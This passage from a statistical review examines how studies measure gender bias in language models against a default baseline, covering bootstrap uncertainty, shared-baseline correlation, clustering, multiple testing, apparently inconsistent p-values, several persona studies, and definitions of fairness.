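A bootstrap can include the baseline's uncertainty. It estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the version for two samples, which for stories would run as follows:

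1. Draw 112 stories at random from the 112 conditioned ones, putting each back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 5,700 stories from the unconditioned ones in the same way.
3. Subtract the second average gap from the first.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

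Skipping the second step would repeat the one-sample test's mistake of treating an estimated average as exact. In Hesterberg's example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and ten of extended cable, and found averages of 9.21 and 6.87 minutes. Resampling both groups gives a standard error of 0.76 minutes for the difference of 2.34 minutes. Resampling only the basic channels would understate it as 0.42.

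Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average of many scores, where the formula gives nearly the same answer. A bootstrap is more useful for results without a simple formula, such as a gap calculated from pooled words or a change in the size of the gap. Feng and colleagues, for example, used one to carry the default's uncertainty into their Amplification Gap. Hesterberg warns that the middle-95% interval is too narrow for small samples, so a bootstrap can't make up for having only three stories in the baseline.

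### One baseline, many changes

A model's changes for all 28 attributes are measured from the same baseline, so if that baseline is 0.05 too high by chance, all 28 changes are 0.05 too low. A single error could therefore push them all toward women, so even if most of them point that way, they are not separate pieces of evidence.

If the two spreads are equal, the correlation between the errors of two attributes' changes is

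$$\frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_0}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of stories for each attribute. This is only 0.02 with 112 stories per attribute and 5,700 in the baseline, but 0.43 with a baseline of 150. A bootstrap can reproduce the shared error by drawing one new baseline sample in each repetition and subtracting its average from every attribute.

Medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same problem. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021) explain in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* that sharing a control group lowers the chance of at least one false finding, compared with running separate trials. But false findings then tend to occur together, because an unusual control group affects every comparison.

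*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The children's story study could run this test on its three existing batches of unconditioned stories. If the batch averages differed by more than chance allows, a standard error calculated from the pooled stories would not account for that difference.

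### Why high baselines seem to fall furthest

A shared baseline also complicates comparisons between models. Across the five models, the change from no attribute to one attribute has a correlation of −0.97 with the baseline. This correlation alone does not show that naming an attribute reduces bias most in the most biased models, because the change is calculated by subtracting the baseline, which can itself produce a negative correlation.

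But the baseline is part of the change, so the two would be correlated even if attributes had no such effect. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the correlation for any set of before-and-after scores:

$$\text{corr}(Y_1 - Y_0,\, Y_0) = \frac{r s_1 - s_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + s_1^2 - 2 r s_0 s_1}}$$

In this formula, $Y_0$ is the baseline, $Y_1$ is the later score, $r$ is the correlation between them, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are their spreads across patients, or here across models. If the two scores are unrelated ($r = 0$) and equally spread out, the correlation between the baseline and the change is −0.71. A model with a high baseline then tends to have a large fall because its later score is likely to be nearer the average.

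Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from this pattern before. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs found that pressure fell most in patients who started with the highest pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. The association disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

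In the children's story study, the correlation also depends almost entirely on R1-7B, the only model with a baseline below zero and the only one whose gap rose. Across the other four models, the correlation is about +0.6. Clifton and Clifton recommend a regression that predicts the later score from the baseline and the treatment, but five models are too few for that. Plotting the conditioned gaps against the baselines would at least limit the baseline to one axis.

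### Are there 1,495 observations or twelve?

GPT-4o's 1,495 stories with a masculine attribute cover only twelve attributes. The stories are clustered by attribute, since those about "reckless" characters share something that those about "leadership" don't. Whether this clustering affects the standard error depends on the claim being made.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes between how a model performs on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and how it would perform on the wider population of similar questions. Likewise, a claim based on the stories can be about these twelve attributes only, or about traits that people consider masculine in general. Writing more stories about the same twelve attributes makes the narrower claim more precise, but after a while it does little to make the broader one more precise.

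Suppose the average changes for the twelve attributes have a standard deviation of 0.26. For the broad claim, the standard error of their mean is 0.26 divided by the square root of 12, or 0.075. This is more than three times the 0.022 we would get by treating all 1,495 stories as independent. Miller found similar ratios in real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, allowing for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

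A bootstrap for the broad claim has to resample whole attributes, each with all its stories. *A Calibrated Instrument* similarly resamples each question with all its paraphrases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every story as independent, although each of their 50 occupations appears under every personality and both genders.

Prompt wording is another source of error that more stories can't reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the error in AI evaluations by source, including the test items, the prompt wording, and the model that grades the answers. In tests of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals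 shrank while the error from the other sources stayed the same.

Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in Messing's safety test, and the choice of grading model contributed far more. Wording may matter more for gender, because Gao and Kreiss's small edits strongly affected pronouns. Masoudian and colleagues used one wording of the unconditioned prompt. If equally reasonable wordings gave baselines with a standard deviation of 0.05, a claim about the model's default for toddlers' stories in general would have a margin of error of at least ±0.10, even with a million stories.

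### Testing 28 attributes at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one of every twenty cases where there is no effect. If none of the 28 attributes affected a model and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 76%. Testing five such models would take 140 tests and produce about seven false positives on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 28 attributes, each result would need a p-value below 0.0018, and a change would have to exceed about 0.25 instead of 0.16. Lee and colleagues warn that such strict thresholds can make real effects very hard to detect when there are many tests. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. This allows a few false findings in a long list but misses fewer real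 effects.

Statisticians disagree about whether a shared control group always requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that trials of distinct treatments should not require one. By that reasoning, a researcher who set out to study "caring" could test it at the usual significance level, whatever other attributes were in the dataset. But a researcher who looks through 28 attributes and reports the largest change needs a correction, because they used the data to choose which attribute to report.

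### A p-value that is too large

For GPT-4o's change of +0.097 with masculine attributes, Masoudian and colleagues report a p-value of 0.217, which they interpret as no significant further increase in the gap. A one-sample test on the stories could not have produced that number:

1. A p-value of 0.217 means that the average change is about 1.23 times its standard error, so the standard error must be about 0.079.
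2. The standard error is the spread divided by the square root of 1,495, which is 38.7. The spread would therefore have to be about 3.0.
3. No set of numbers between −1 and +1 can have a spread that large. With an average gap of +0.529 (the baseline plus the change), the maximum is 0.85.
4. At that maximum, the change is 4.4 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.00001.

Including the baseline's uncertainty doesn't close the difference. Even with only 800 unconditioned stories, the p-value would be about 0.01.

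The test may have used different data from those described. A sample of about 117 stories, roughly as many as GPT-4o wrote for one attribute, could give 0.217, and so could a test on the twelve attribute averages if their standard deviation was about 0.26. The test may also have used a different baseline. If it subtracted +0.432 while the published change used about +0.34, as the mismatch between the study's two tables suggests, the tested change would have been close to zero.

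None of these explains all the study's p-values. R1-7B's change with feminine attributes was only +0.029, yet its reported p-value is 0.001. With 1,400 stories and a spread of 0.85, the p-value should be about 0.20. A p-value of 0.001 would require a spread of about 0.33, which is surprisingly small for the model with the shortest stories.

Of the study's 30 p-values, 25 are below 0.01, which Masoudian and colleagues cite as confirmation that the changes are not random. The p-values are weak evidence either way until someone recalculates them from the stories. In particular, the p-value of 0.217 is no reason to dismiss GPT-4o's increase. If the published change and baseline are right, the increase is real for these twelve attributes, though perhaps not for masculine traits in general.

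### Do the changes match the psychology labels?

Masoudian and colleagues also checked how often the direction of a change matched the attribute's label. A story with a masculine attribute agrees if its gap is above the model's baseline, and a story with a feminine attribute agrees if its gap is below. Agreement averaged 60.1% overall, 63.7% for masculine attributes and 56.5% for feminine ones. GPT-4o had the highest total, 64.7%, and R1-7B the lowest, 51.3%. The researchers found that every model except R1-7B was significantly above 50%, which they describe as random agreement.

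However, if an attribute has no effect, its stories may not agree with its label 50% of the time. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 default stories have only male words and 30 have only female words. The baseline is +0.40, so the male stories are above it and the female stories are below it. An attribute with no effect will produce the same 70–30 split, so its stories will agree with a masculine label 70% of the time and with a feminine label 30% of the time.

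The right benchmark for masculine attributes is the share of unconditioned stories above the baseline, and for feminine attributes it is the share below. These shares depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its average. If 60 stories had a gap of +0.2 and 40 had a gap of +0.8, the baseline would be +0.44, but only 40% of the stories would be above it. With equal numbers of masculine and feminine stories, the two benchmarks average 50%. The study's two groups are nearly the same size, so a 50% benchmark suits the overall result, but it doesn't suit either group alone.

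Masoudian and colleagues do not report these shares, so the 63.7% and 56.5% cannot show whether models follow masculine stereotypes more closely than feminine ones. But one can avoid the benchmark by comparing the two groups with each other. Subtracting the feminine agreement rate from 100% gives the share of stories with feminine attributes that were above the baseline:

| Model | Above baseline, masculine attribute | Above baseline, feminine attribute | Difference (points) |
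|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 56.9% | 54.1% | 2.8 |
| R1-32B | 63.0% | 46.1% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 44.2% | 21.1 |
| R1-70B | 64.8% | 35.9% | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 38.5% | 29.2 |

If neither group of attributes had any effect, the difference would be about zero whatever the default was. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points with this many stories, so the two groups clearly have different effects in four models but not in R1-7B.

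Agreement varied widely between attributes, which the averages do not show. GPT-4o's agreement was 95% for "reckless" and 31% for "assertiveness", although both have a masculine label and therefore the same benchmark. At least one of the two must have an effect, because each has more than 100 stories and the rates are 64 points apart. Averaged over the models, agreement was highest for "bad ending", at 76%, and lowest for "indecisive", at 43%.

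Masoudian and colleagues also took a majority vote of the five models on each attribute, and the vote matched the label for 19 of 24. The agreement rates for individual attributes suggest that these were 11 of the 12 masculine attributes and 8 of the 12 feminine ones. If most default stories were above the baseline, masculine attributes would match even if they had no effect, so the feminine matches would be the stronger evidence.

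### Does the pattern grow with model size?

Masoudian and colleagues conclude that larger models follow the psychological labels more closely. In the DeepSeek family, agreement rises from 51.3% for R1-7B to 58.3% for R1-32B and 64.5% for R1-70B, and they report a correlation of 0.98 between size and agreement. With only three models, even a correlation that high has a p-value of about 0.13, and if agreement were unrelated to size, it would still rise with each larger model one time in six.

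They also report a rank correlation of 0.95 between model size and the size of the change. Three models without ties can't produce that value, since their only possible rank correlations are ±0.5 and ±1. Using two changes per model, one for masculine and one for feminine attributes, gives a close value of 0.96 in the single-attribute setting. The same calculation gives 0.60 for two attributes and 0.48 for six. The six changes in each calculation also aren't independent observations, because each model contributes two that share its baseline.

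The three models differ in their earlier training as well as in size and the switch from Qwen to Llama. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the family, R1-7B started from a model specialised in mathematics, and R1-70B from one that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. A mathematics model may write poor stories for reasons unrelated to its size.

The two OpenAI models add little evidence about the effect of size. GPT-4o agreed with the labels more often than GPT-4o mini (64.7% against 60.5%), a difference too large to be chance if the stories are independent. It also had larger changes in three of the four comparisons with one or two attributes, but in one of those three the changes were nearly equal (0.165 against 0.163). Testing the effect of size would require a family with more models, all trained on the same data in the same way.

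## What have other studies found by comparing with a default condition?

Several other studies compare how a model behaves when it plays a character, called a persona, with how it behaves by default. The prompt describes the persona, and the baseline is the same task without one.

### Personas and harmful replies

Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, gave two early chatbots, Blender and DialoGPT, one-sentence personas such as "I am a woman". They tested 17 personas and a no-persona baseline, and recorded the percentage of harmless replies on four tests. These are some of Blender's results:

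| A reply passes if it | No persona | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is not offensive | 92.7 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| Does not agree with an insult about a group | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| Does not react negatively to the idea that a group can do a job | 69.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Uses no gendered pronoun for a worker of unstated gender | 35.9 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Average | 68.3 | 86.3 | 85.5 |

The average rose for every persona, to at least 83.9 for Blender and from 77.4 to at least 85.8 for DialoGPT. Sheng and colleagues concluded that personas can reduce harm. But most of Blender's improvement comes from the pronoun test, which accounts for 79% of the rise for the "woman" persona, and 13 of the 17 personas made Blender worse on offensiveness.

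Even the pronoun result may have little to do with gender. When the prompt asked for a chef's name, Blender without a persona replied that it didn't know "his name". With a persona, it replied that it didn't know the chef and was not a good cook. The second reply passes because it changes the subject, and Sheng and colleagues suspect that personas often have this effect. The no-persona baseline may also have been unusual for these models, because the researchers had trained DialoGPT further on conversations that begin with a persona, and Blender's training data included such conversations too.

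Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, also included a no-persona condition. They tested 162 personas on four models, including ChatGPT, and concluded that personas do not reduce harmfulness. When the prompt was a toxic text to continue, 83.09% of replies were non-toxic with a persona and 87.63% without one. The other four measures changed by about one percentage point or less.

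The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Wan and colleagues did not use the pronoun and job tests on which Blender had improved most. Their main measure, the Harmful Difference Score, also does not include the default condition. It is the variance of the pass rates across personas, so it would be close to zero if every persona made a model more harmful by the same amount.

### Personality and stereotyped language

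Kumar and colleagues used personality traits instead of demographic groups. Six models wrote 23,400 short texts, such as a teacher's lesson plan or an electrician's wiring diagram, in the role of Indian workers in 50 occupations. The texts were in English and Hindi. The prompts covered nine traits, each with a high and a low description. Six traits come from HEXACO, a standard model of personality, and the other three are the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

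In all twelve combinations of model and language, adding a personality increased the share of texts that leaned toward male-stereotyped language. The increase ranged from 0.4 percentage points for Mixtral in English (55.3% to 55.7%) to 21.4 for Gemma in English (32.7% to 54.1%).

A regression with the no-personality prompt as its reference gave these results for each trait:

- Toward male stereotypes: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, agreeableness, honesty-humility and conscientiousness, with a smaller shift for narcissism.
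- Toward female stereotypes: openness and emotionality.
- No significant shift: extraversion.

In discussing differences between models, Kumar and colleagues write that Dark Triad traits amplify male-stereotyped language and prosocial traits reduce it. Their regression doesn't support the claim about prosocial traits. Agreeableness and honesty-humility, which are both prosocial, shifted the texts toward male stereotypes about as much as Machiavellianism did.

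The effects also appear to combine each trait's high and low descriptions, which matters a great deal. The study lists average scores for male personas by model and language. Averaging those twelve figures gives:

| Trait | High description | Low description |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +0.018 | +0.017 |
| Psychopathy | +0.013 | +0.016 |
| Honesty-humility | +0.010 | +0.011 |
| Agreeableness | +0.008 | +0.018 |
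| Conscientiousness | +0.014 | −0.006 |
| Openness | −0.021 | +0.003 |

The texts were equally male-stereotyped whether the prompt described the man writing them as scheming or straightforward. The shift from the baseline therefore can't be due to a high level of Machiavellianism. The low-Machiavellianism description also mentions manipulation and control, if only to reject them, and mentioning those themes may affect the score either way. For conscientiousness and openness, however, the level clearly matters.

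### A baseline with a different mix of people

The baseline in Kumar and colleagues' study has one text by a man, one by a woman and one by a worker of unstated gender for each occupation, model and language. The texts with a personality are only by men and women, so comparing the two sets directly mixes the effect of personality with the effect of leaving out workers of unstated gender.

Suppose 62% of texts by men lean male, 44% of those by women and 50% of those by neutral workers. The baseline average across all three groups is then 52%. Even if adding a personality had no effect, the average for men and women alone would be 53%, one point higher. An error of that size could explain Mixtral's rise of 0.4 points but not Gemma's rise of 21.4. The main regression reduces the problem by including the worker's gender.

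The same problem is more serious in another of the study's regressions, which includes gender but not personality. About 95% of the texts by male and female personas have a personality, but none of the neutral texts do, so the coefficients for these personas include the average effect of adding a personality. This could explain why the male persona seemed to have a larger effect than the female one, since personality generally moved texts toward male stereotypes.

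### What human readers noticed

To check the results, three people read 50 pairs of texts in each language and chose the more gender-stereotyped text in each pair. The two texts had the same occupation and gender, but only one had a personality. By majority vote, the readers chose the text with a personality in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 52% to 78% for English and 58% to 83% for Hindi, but both results are probably better than chance.

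The readers had to choose one text even if they saw no difference. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the check did not measure the absolute severity of the stereotyping. A result of 72% could come from barely noticeable or extreme differences. The readers also did not say whether a text was stereotypically male or female, so their votes support the claim that personality adds stereotyping but not the direction of the shifts.

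In two texts Llama 3.3 wrote from prompts for a domestic worker with high psychopathy, the woman plans to shrink her employers' clothes and give them stomachaches, while the man orders biryani at their expense. The direction of a score would not reveal this difference. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as a stereotype of women as covertly aggressive and men as openly defiant, although a single pair of texts is only an illustration.

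### When the tone changes but the gap does not

A persona can make a model's texts more positive without changing how it treats men and women relative to each other. Feng and colleagues measured the two effects separately in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model a persona high or low in one HEXACO trait and had it continue sentences about people and groups, in the style of Wikipedia. Software rated the sentiment of each text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

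Their Between-Group Sentiment Gap is the average absolute difference in sentiment between all pairs of groups:

$$\text{BGSG} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $\mu_i$ is the average sentiment of texts about group $i$. With only men and women, there is one pair, so the gap is simply the absolute difference between their averages. The Amplification Gap is the change from the model's default:

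$$\text{AmpGap} = \text{BGSG}_{\text{persona}} - \text{BGSG}_{\text{default}}$$

An invented example shows how the two measures work:

| Prompt | Texts about men | Texts about women | Sentiment gap | Amplification Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.40 | +0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Persona A | +0.60 | +0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Persona B | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Persona C | +0.60 | +0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

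Persona A makes all the texts warmer by the same amount, so the gap does not change. Persona B removes the gap. Persona C reverses it, so men receive the warmer texts, but its Amplification Gap is also zero because the formula does not depend on which group's texts are warmer.

Feng and colleagues calculated 144 Amplification Gaps, one for each combination of three models, twelve personas and four subjects (gender, race, religion and politics). Only a small minority had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so about seven intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no persona had any effect.

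For gender, these were each model's default gap and its lowest and highest gaps with a persona, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Default | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.170 (0.041 to 0.300) | 0.009, high openness (0.002 to 0.171) | 0.223, low emotionality (0.092 to 0.351) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.189 (0.056 to 0.326) | 0.092, high extraversion (0.005 to 0.244) | 0.215, high emotionality (0.037 to 0.387) |
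| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 (0.003 to 0.217) | 0.003, high openness (0.002 to 0.144) | 0.363, low agreeableness (0.127 to 0.600) |

Feng and colleagues single out only one gender result as reliable. The gender gap increased when Llama was given a persona with low agreeableness, one that holds grudges and angers easily. They give the increase as 0.28, although the gaps they list differ by 0.30. Readers cannot tell from the gaps alone whether the texts became less kind to men or to women.

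The intervals are wide because each gap compares only 50 texts about men with 50 about women. Small samples also inflate an absolute gap, since chance differences in either direction count as positive. Judging by its interval, Llama would show a gap of about 0.06 even if it treated men and women identically, which is close to its default gap of 0.064. An interval that starts just above zero is not evidence of a real difference, because an absolute value cannot be negative.

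The results also depend on how sentiment is rated. When Feng and colleagues had another language model rate a smaller set of texts, the two methods agreed on the direction of the change in tone in 75.7% of the 144 cases, but on the direction of the change in the gap in only 54.2%. Some disagreement is unsurprising with four texts per group and persona, but the check gives little support to any individual Amplification Gap.

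### Scores with no room to rise

Feng and colleagues also gave the models a word-association test, which forces a choice between two names or groups for every word in a list. GPT-4o mini's default answers for "power" show how the scoring works. The model assigned "weak", "submissive" and "timid" to Dianne, and "command", "strong", "dominant", "confident" and "follow" to Steve. All three of Dianne's words are on the powerless side, and four of Steve's five are on the powerful side:

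$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{3}+\frac{4}{5}-1 = 0.8$$

A score of +1 means every choice fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall association, and −1 means every choice goes against it. Averaged over eight topics, including age, race, disability and power, the default scores were 0.98 for GPT-4o mini, 1.00 for DeepSeek and 0.93 for Llama.

These defaults are so close to the maximum that a persona could raise the averages by at most 0.02, 0 and 0.07. Because of this ceiling effect, a persona might strengthen the association without the test showing it. Scores had room to rise on only a few topics, such as power for GPT-4o mini and science for Llama, where the default was 0.54.

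The scores could still fall, but they rarely did, which Feng and colleagues consider important. Most changes were zero, and the largest was −0.43. However, the forced choice can also hide a fall. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a model that slightly preferred Steve for "strong" should give the same answer as one that strongly preferred him. A persona could therefore weaken many such preferences without changing any answers.

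The models' multiple-choice answers are more direct evidence that personas don't remedy bias. Feng and colleagues asked questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the right choice was always "unknown". No persona consistently reduced stereotyped answers. With a persona low in honesty-humility, Llama reached the maximum bias score of 100 for both physical appearance and social class.

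A bias score can also become unstable when a model nearly always gives the right answer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) used similar questions about gender to compare a standard prompt with one that told models to think step by step. The paper's bias score counts only the answers that choose a side. On one benchmark, the larger Qwen model answered "unknown" 99.89% of the time with the standard prompt and 99.93% with the step-by-step one. The model scored −1 both times, which would suggest an extreme bias against the usual stereotypes. If the study used all 2,836 ambiguous gender questions in the benchmark, which fits both percentages, the first score comes from three answers and the second from two.

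A bias score can fall even when the model gives more stereotyped answers. For the smaller Qwen model on another benchmark, step-by-step prompting reduced the score from 0.66 to 0.415, but the share of "unknown" answers also fell, from 81.6% to 74.5%. Stereotyped answers therefore rose from about 15% of all questions to 18%, and answers that went against the stereotype from about 3% to 7%.

### Which group moved?

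*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports separate averages for men and women, so readers can tell which average changed when the gap between them widens.

Before studying students, they had Llama 3.3 write 1,600 career plans for fictional graduates. The biographies of the men and women were identical except for names and pronouns. One prompt told the model to avoid gender stereotypes, and the other told it to follow them. A classifier then measured the share of sentences with agentic language:

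| Prompt | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Change | +0.021 | −0.303 | +0.324 |

The fall in the women's score accounts for about 94% of the change in the gap, and the small rise in the men's score was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The gap would have grown by the same amount if the men's score had risen to 0.934 and the women's had stayed at 0.591. An employer would then see unusually ambitious men, whereas an employer reading the actual plans would see women with little ambition.

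The neutral prompt explicitly tells the model not to be biased, so it is not an unconditioned default. The change is therefore the difference between results under two instructions, and does not show how far either instruction moved the model from its usual behaviour.

With the neutral prompt, the model treated men and women equally but favored jobs that are mostly done by men in the United States, recommending them to 67.5% of each group. With the biased prompt, it recommended these jobs to 54.5% of men and 0% of women, and it recommended jobs mostly done by women to 93.5% of women.

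Hossain and colleagues then asked 123 university students to write one career plan each, either without AI or with help from a model that had one of the two prompts:

| Help with writing | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral AI | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased AI | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

The men and women in the table are the subjects of the plans, not the students who wrote them. As before, the biased model mainly lowered the scores of plans about women. None of the students who used it reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

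The choice of baseline affects the size of the result and the direction of the men's change. Compared with the neutral AI, the biased AI widened the gap by 0.210, with men's scores up 0.047 and women's down 0.163. Compared with writing without AI, it widened the gap by 0.125, with men's scores down 0.027 and women's down 0.151. The 95% intervals, calculated from the study's averages and standard deviations, are about 0.08 to 0.34 for the first increase and −0.02 to 0.27 for the second. The evidence that a biased AI widens the gap is therefore weaker when the baseline is writing without AI, although the fall in women's scores was significant against both baselines.

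Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may reduce stereotyping, because 39% of the plans written with the neutral AI recommended a job done mostly by people of the graduate's own gender, compared with 45% of those written without AI. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.656). The gap in agentic language was also smaller with the neutral AI, but most of that reduction comes from a lower score for men, and it could also be due to chance.

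### Where the studies agree and why their scores don't combine

The studies agree that a short instruction can move a model's scores away from their default, and that the effect depends on the model and the measure. Two studies, by Feng and colleagues and by Pearman and colleagues, tested whether a prompt reliably reduces bias, and both found that it does not. Several results also show that the gap between men and women can stay the same when both shift together, as when every text becomes warmer or everyone is steered toward jobs done mostly by men.

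The size of the effects is much harder to compare, because the scores measure different things:

| Study | Baseline | A positive change means |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | No persona | More harmless replies |
| Kumar and colleagues | No personality | Language closer to male stereotypes |
| Feng and colleagues | No personality | A larger difference in sentiment between groups |
| Pearman and colleagues | No instruction to reason step by step | More stereotyped answers among those that choose a side |
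| Hossain and colleagues | A prompt that forbids stereotyping, or no AI | More agentic language about men relative to women |

An increase of 0.1 on one of these scales cannot be converted into an increase on another. Dividing each change by the spread of the scores on its scale would put the changes in the same units, but a change in sentiment would still not be equivalent to a change in agentic language.

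Results with opposite signs can be compatible when they measure different things. In the children's stories, feminine attributes such as "caring" and "empathetic" generally moved the gender gap toward women. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, agreeableness moved the workers' texts toward male-stereotyped language. The prompts for the children's stories left the characters' gender open, and the score was based on counts of gendered words. The prompts for the workers' texts usually fixed the writer's gender, and the score measured the style of the language. A caring character could therefore be more likely to be a girl even if an agreeable electrician, man or woman, writes in a more stereotypically male way.

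## What can the change not show about fairness?

A change from baseline shows how far an attribute moved a model's score, but fairness also depends on where the score ended up. In this invented example, the word "caring" moves the gap by −0.10 in three models and has no effect on a fourth:

| Model | Baseline | Change | Gap with "caring" | Male share with "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.80 | −0.10 | +0.70 | 85% |
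| B | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 52.5% |
| C | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 30% |
| D | +0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | 90% |

Model A uses almost six male words for every female one, model B uses nearly equal numbers, and model C uses more than two female words for every male one. Model D changes least from its baseline, but its stories are the most lopsided of the four, so a small change doesn't show that a model is fair.

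The children's story study also has two models with similar changes but different resulting gaps. Feminine attributes changed R1-7B's gap by −0.068 in the two-attribute setting and GPT-4o mini's by −0.063 in the six-attribute setting. Adding these changes to the reported baselines gives a gap of −0.125 for R1-7B, or about 44% male words, and +0.405 for GPT-4o mini, or about 70%.

Ranking models by their changes can also produce contradictory results. With one attribute in the prompt, R1-70B had both the largest fall for feminine attributes (−0.225) and the largest rise for masculine ones (+0.144). It would therefore rank first both for reducing a male lean and for increasing it. Both figures reflect how strongly the model reacts to stereotyped words.

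The change from baseline does not show which models are fairer, and a change near zero does not show that a model is fit for use. A model that ignored the attribute would also show zero change.

### When a stereotype evens out the numbers

Masoudian and colleagues say that feminine attributes "mitigate" bias when they lower the gap of a model that leans toward men. The gap can shrink because the model applied a stereotype, so mitigation in this sense isn't always an improvement. In their introduction, they warn that stories about gossiping could reinforce gendered expectations if they are consistently about female characters. Yet when "gossiping" makes a model that usually writes about boys write about girls more often, the gap falls toward zero, which in their terms is mitigation.

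Their results suggest that this happens. In GPT-4o mini, 79% of the "gossiping" stories had a gap below the model's baseline, compared with about 35% of the stories with a masculine attribute.

Whether such a fall is good depends on what one means by fairness. One meaning is balance, which requires equal numbers of men and women. Another is independence, which requires that a character's traits reveal nothing about the character's gender. Three invented models, all with a baseline of +0.40, show how the two can diverge:

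| Model | Gap with "gossiping" | Gap with "leadership" | Average of the two | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| F | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| G | 0 | +0.60 | +0.30 | 0.60 |

Model E satisfies independence but not balance, because both kinds of story have the same surplus of boys. Model F is balanced overall only because its stories about girls who gossip offset its stories about boys who lead.

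Model G's "gossiping" stories contain equal numbers of female and male words, and its change of −0.40 would count as mitigation. But only 20% of the gendered words in its "leadership" stories are female. If a child hears equal numbers of gendered words from the two kinds of story, 71% of the female words come from stories about gossip, compared with 38% of the male ones.

The relevant measure for balance is the absolute gap, averaged over the mix of stories that readers will get. For independence, it is the difference in the gap between attributes within a model, and the baseline cancels out of that difference. A gap of zero under every attribute would satisfy both, at least on average.

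In the children's story study, the two measures put the models in different orders. The table leaves out R1-7B, which often failed to portray the requested attribute:

| Model | Default gap | Masculine change minus feminine change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.468 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | +0.432 | 0.303 |
| R1-32B | +0.426 | 0.197 |
| R1-70B | +0.386 | 0.369 |

Of the four models, GPT-4o mini comes closest to independence even though its default is the least balanced. R1-70B has the most balanced default but is furthest from independence. The defaults are fairly close together, and the doubts about the study's baselines apply to the defaults but not to the differences in the last column.

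Muthukumarana and colleagues start from a principle close to independence. They argue that when a prompt gives no information about a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the story. Their prompts specify the gender and leave the traits open, whereas the prompts for the children's stories specify a trait and leave the gender open. Independence covers both cases, because if gender does not help predict traits, the reverse is also true.

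### More women, described differently

Equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee equal portrayals. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined both the numbers and the portrayals in text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the models for personas and biographies for 63 occupations without stating a gender, then classified each text by gender using its pronouns and titles such as "Mrs."

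On average, the models wrote about more women than men. They wrote mostly about women even for most occupations that men dominate in the United States, though not for manual ones such as plumber and carpenter.

To find out whether the texts also described women and men differently, Mickel and colleagues compared their vocabulary:

1. For each occupation, generate texts until there are at least 100 about women and 100 about men. Skip occupations in which either gender makes up less than 10%.
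2. List the words that are significantly more common for one gender than for the other.
3. Make the same lists from texts whose prompts asked for a woman or a man.
4. Check whether each list from step 2 is closer in meaning to the requested women's list or the requested men's list.

For the last step, they represent each word as an embedding, find its distance to the nearest word on the other list, and average these distances. Their bias score for a list $S$ is:

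$$\Delta(S) = d(S, \text{requested women}) - d(S, \text{requested men})$$

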